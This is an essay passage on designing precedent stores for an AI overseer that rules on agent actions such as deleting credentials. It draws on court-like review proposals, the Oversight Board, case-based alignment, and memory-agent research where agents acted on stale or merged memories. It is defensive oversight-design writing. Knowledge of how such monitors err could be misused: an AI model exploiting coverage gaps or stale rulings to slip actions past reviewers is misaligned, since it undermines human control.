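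A simplified example shows how a sensible court could end up there. Suppose it has allowed a deletion with a 2-day-old backup and blocked one with a 30-day-old backup. The right cut-off is 8 days, but as far as the court knows it could equally well be anywhere in between. A wrong ruling costs 1 for each day between the backup's age and the cut-off. An investigation costs 1 and always finds the right answer. If the two nearest opposing rulings are L days apart and the new case is d days from the closer one, following that ruling has an expected cost of:

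d² / (2L)

The court investigates when this is more than 1.

1. A 6-day-old backup comes up. Here d is 4 and L is 28, so the expected cost is 0.29. The court allows the deletion without investigating.
2. A 16-day-old backup has an expected cost of 3.5. The court investigates and blocks the deletion, which cuts L to 14.
3. A 9-day-old backup has an expected cost of 1.75. The court investigates and blocks again, which cuts L to 7.
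4. Another 6-day-old backup comes up. It is now closer to the blocked case than to the allowed one, and the expected cost is 0.64. The court blocks the deletion without investigating.

The court has treated identical backups differently, and the later ruling is the wrong one. The mistake will also last. With L at 7 the expected cost never rises above 0.88, so the court has no reason to investigate again. (A court that also counted the benefit to later cases would investigate more.)

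An overseer that used the nearest ruling to save reviewers' time could keep making the same kind of error. Occasionally sending reviewers a case that doesn't seem worth their time would help reveal the error. The example also assumes that there is a right answer to discover and that cases differ only on a scale the court already knows. Neither assumption holds for the credentials deletion, where the new feature isn't on that scale.

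### A court inside the AI company

AI companies publish long statements of principle for their models. In *Courts for AI Constitutions*, Darmon and Reed (2026) propose that each company have a standing court to interpret these principles when novel questions arise.

1. Users flag responses that they think break the principles, and the model flags cases where it is unsure how the principles apply.
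2. An AI system sorts the flags. It looks for real ambiguity that no precedent settles, for principles in conflict, and for questions that affect many users.
3. A court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff chooses which of the remaining cases to hear. It investigates them itself and invites written comments from the public.
4. The court publishes its decision and reasons. The company uses these opinions to train its next model, and current models can consult them while working.

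The sorting step tests for almost exactly what an overseer needs to know, which is whether a precedent settles the case. But several features would work badly for coverage gaps. Darmon and Reed suggest first screening for issues that enough users have flagged, but a new kind of case starts with one flag at most. Users are also more likely to complain about a refusal than about a risky action that gave them what they wanted, and the third parties it harmed may never see the button. The model itself flags a case only when it is unsure, and it may be confident about the credentials deletion.

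A court that waits for public comments is also too slow to rule on a command that is about to run. A developer could have an on-call reviewer decide the case itself, without binding later cases, and the court would then decide what the precedent should be.

The sorting system would make far more decisions than the court, and a rejected flag would normally end the matter. The same problem arises in EU law, where a 2024 judgment extended the duty to give reasons to the procedure by which Slovenia's top court selects appeals. *Obligation to Refer or to State Reasons for Non-Referral* warns that a rigorous version of this duty could make such courts less effective. Writing reasons takes a sorting model much less time than it takes a judge, so the developer could require them for every rejected flag and have people check a sample.

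### Why the Oversight Board had little reach

The closest precedent for such a court is the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. Darmon and Reed think it largely failed. It issued fewer than 250 decisions in five years, while Meta made hundreds of billions of its own. Each Board decision applied only to "identical content with parallel context", so correcting one post changed little else. They also blame part-time members, disputes over who held power, and the Board's position outside the company, which let Meta reject its recommendations.

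The Board's charter, however, requires Meta to carry out rulings on individual posts unless doing so could break the law. Only the Board's broader policy recommendations are optional. The charter also gives the Board's earlier decisions precedential value in later cases. The Board points to policies that Meta changed on its advice, which affect far more posts than the Board could review.

That fairly answers the charge that the Board had no power, but it supports Darmon and Reed's point about reach. The Board's precedents guided its own panels, but the systems that moderated nearly everything else had to follow them only for near-identical posts. An overseer's reviewers would have the same problem if their rulings didn't enter the store the overseer consults.

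Darmon and Reed would put their court inside the company, partly because only the company can retrain its models. The company is then more likely to act on the rulings, but the court loses its independence. A handful of employees would set standards for everyone the model affects, and their employer would have a commercial interest in the rulings. Darmon and Reed leave room for outside members, government officials or judges elected by users. Without something like that, the court might be accurate and consistent and still have a weak claim to authority.

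### Who chooses the similarities that count?

A published opinion helps with later cases only if the overseer can identify which similarities matter. In the *Case Repositories* project, experts chose which facts mattered. Caputo objects that this leaves out non-experts' views and fixes in advance which differences between cases a model can learn from.

Caputo's alternative starts with public deliberation about principles. A language model would write cases that might be examples of each principle, and people would say whether they were and why. In some cases, people who started from different principles would give the same answer without agreeing on the reason, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo thinks these cases would make good fixed points for a model to reason from.

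Rulings whose outcome reviewers agree on would be reliable fixed points, but without a shared reason they might not reach far. If three reviewers block a deletion for three different reasons, the store can safely record only that all the facts together justified blocking it. The ruling then binds only cases where the grounds for blocking are at least as strong, as under the result model.

Caputo also wants people to be able to correct how a model compares cases, much as Congress can pass a law to overturn a court's reading of a statute. For example, people might tell an overseer to stop treating a test environment as a substitute for a backup, which would affect every ruling that relied on that comparison. Because majority votes can override minorities, Caputo would add higher-order principles to protect minority rights. Much of this is untested. When Caputo wrote, the researchers behind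 case-based alignment had not yet used it to train a language model.

### What a stored ruling should contain

Suppose a reviewer blocks the credentials deletion. The stored ruling might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Facts | The command, the list of files, the user's request and the state of the backup |
| Factors | a1, a2, b1, b2 |
| Outcome | Block |
| Reason | b2, because the backup would keep a readable copy of a working key |
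| Scope | Working keys; the reviewer did not consider expired ones |
| Authority | Who ruled, when, and which earlier rulings they had seen |
| Depends on | Backups being unencrypted |

The record of a ruling should include the facts, even though the factors summarise them. Caputo notes that court opinions describe far more than the decision needs, and that later judges use the extra detail to find similarities and differences between cases. The scope and the last field keep the overseer from applying the ruling after the reason for it no longer holds. For example, if the company starts encrypting its backups, the overseer should send the question back to a reviewer.

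### Narrow and broad reasons

The reviewer could have given a much narrower reason, such as "this key, in this backup". The ruling would then decide almost nothing else, and reviewers would soon see a nearly identical case. If the reason had been "it touches credentials", the ruling would settle many more cases, including some the reviewer never imagined, such as a user asking an agent to remove an expired password.

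Reviewers can't be expected to foresee all this while a command is waiting. Before storing the ruling, the system could show them a few variations that change one fact at a time, as in *Case Repositories*. For example, would they still block the deletion if the key had expired, or if the backup were encrypted? Two or three answers would show roughly where the reason for the ruling stops applying, and the overseer should escalate cases beyond that point.

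A broad ruling also changes how mistakes are distributed. Suppose reviewers are wrong 10% of the time, and 21 similar deletions come up. If reviewers decide each one separately, about two rulings will be wrong on average. If they decide the first and the overseer applies that ruling to the rest, the average is the same, but there is a 10% chance that all 21 are wrong.

A ruling that will decide many cases therefore deserves more care. If three reviewers each had a 10% chance of error and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. Reviewers with the same training and instructions will share some errors, so the real improvement would be smaller. A developer could let one person make narrow rulings and require a panel for broad ones.

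### Overruling and stale rulings

Some rulings will turn out to be wrong, and others will go out of date. Courts don't treat precedent as absolute. Caputo gives the example of the US Supreme Court, which once let the government punish speech that created a "clear and present danger" and later replaced this test with a stricter one, "imminent lawless action". The old cases still help explain why the law changed.

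An overseer's store should similarly mark a ruling as overruled instead of deleting it, and record who overruled it and why. Whoever overrules it needs authority over the original question, so a user shouldn't be able to overrule the security team on credentials. If the overseer has recorded which ruling each verdict relied on, people can find the verdicts that may need another look. Some of the damage from a bad ruling will be permanent, which is another reason to be careful with broad rulings that allow irreversible actions.

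Research on AI agents with long-term memory suggests that an overseer may keep using old material even after someone has corrected it. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same test inputs at different stages as their memories filled with ordinary work, and compared the results with those of agents without memory. Unsafe behaviour caused by memory tended to rise as memories accumulated. In one example, an email thread corrected a postcode, but the agent used the old one from its memory. In another, the memory system had combined payments of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another into a general range, and the agent promised a third employee £20,000.

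These memories were notes and correspondence, not rulings, and some of the tests deliberately used inputs likely to cause errors, so the rates don't carry over. But an overseer that relies on stored precedents could make similar errors. It might follow an overruled decision because the text closely matches the new case, or merge two rulings into a rule that neither reviewer made. An ordinary program can easily prevent the first error by removing overruled and expired rulings before the model sees any. To guard against the second, the overseer should have to cite an individual ruling, never just a summary of several.

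Training a model on rulings makes mistakes harder to undo. Darmon and Reed expect a model to generalise from a few well-reasoned opinions to very different cases, which would give their court the reach that the Oversight Board lacked. A mistaken opinion would spread the same way. The company can remove the opinion from a live store in minutes, but a model trained on it may keep applying its reasoning in cases that never mention the opinion. A developer who wants to be able to overrule opinions should therefore make only those in the live store binding on the overseer, and should test after each overruling whether the model still follows the overruled opinion.
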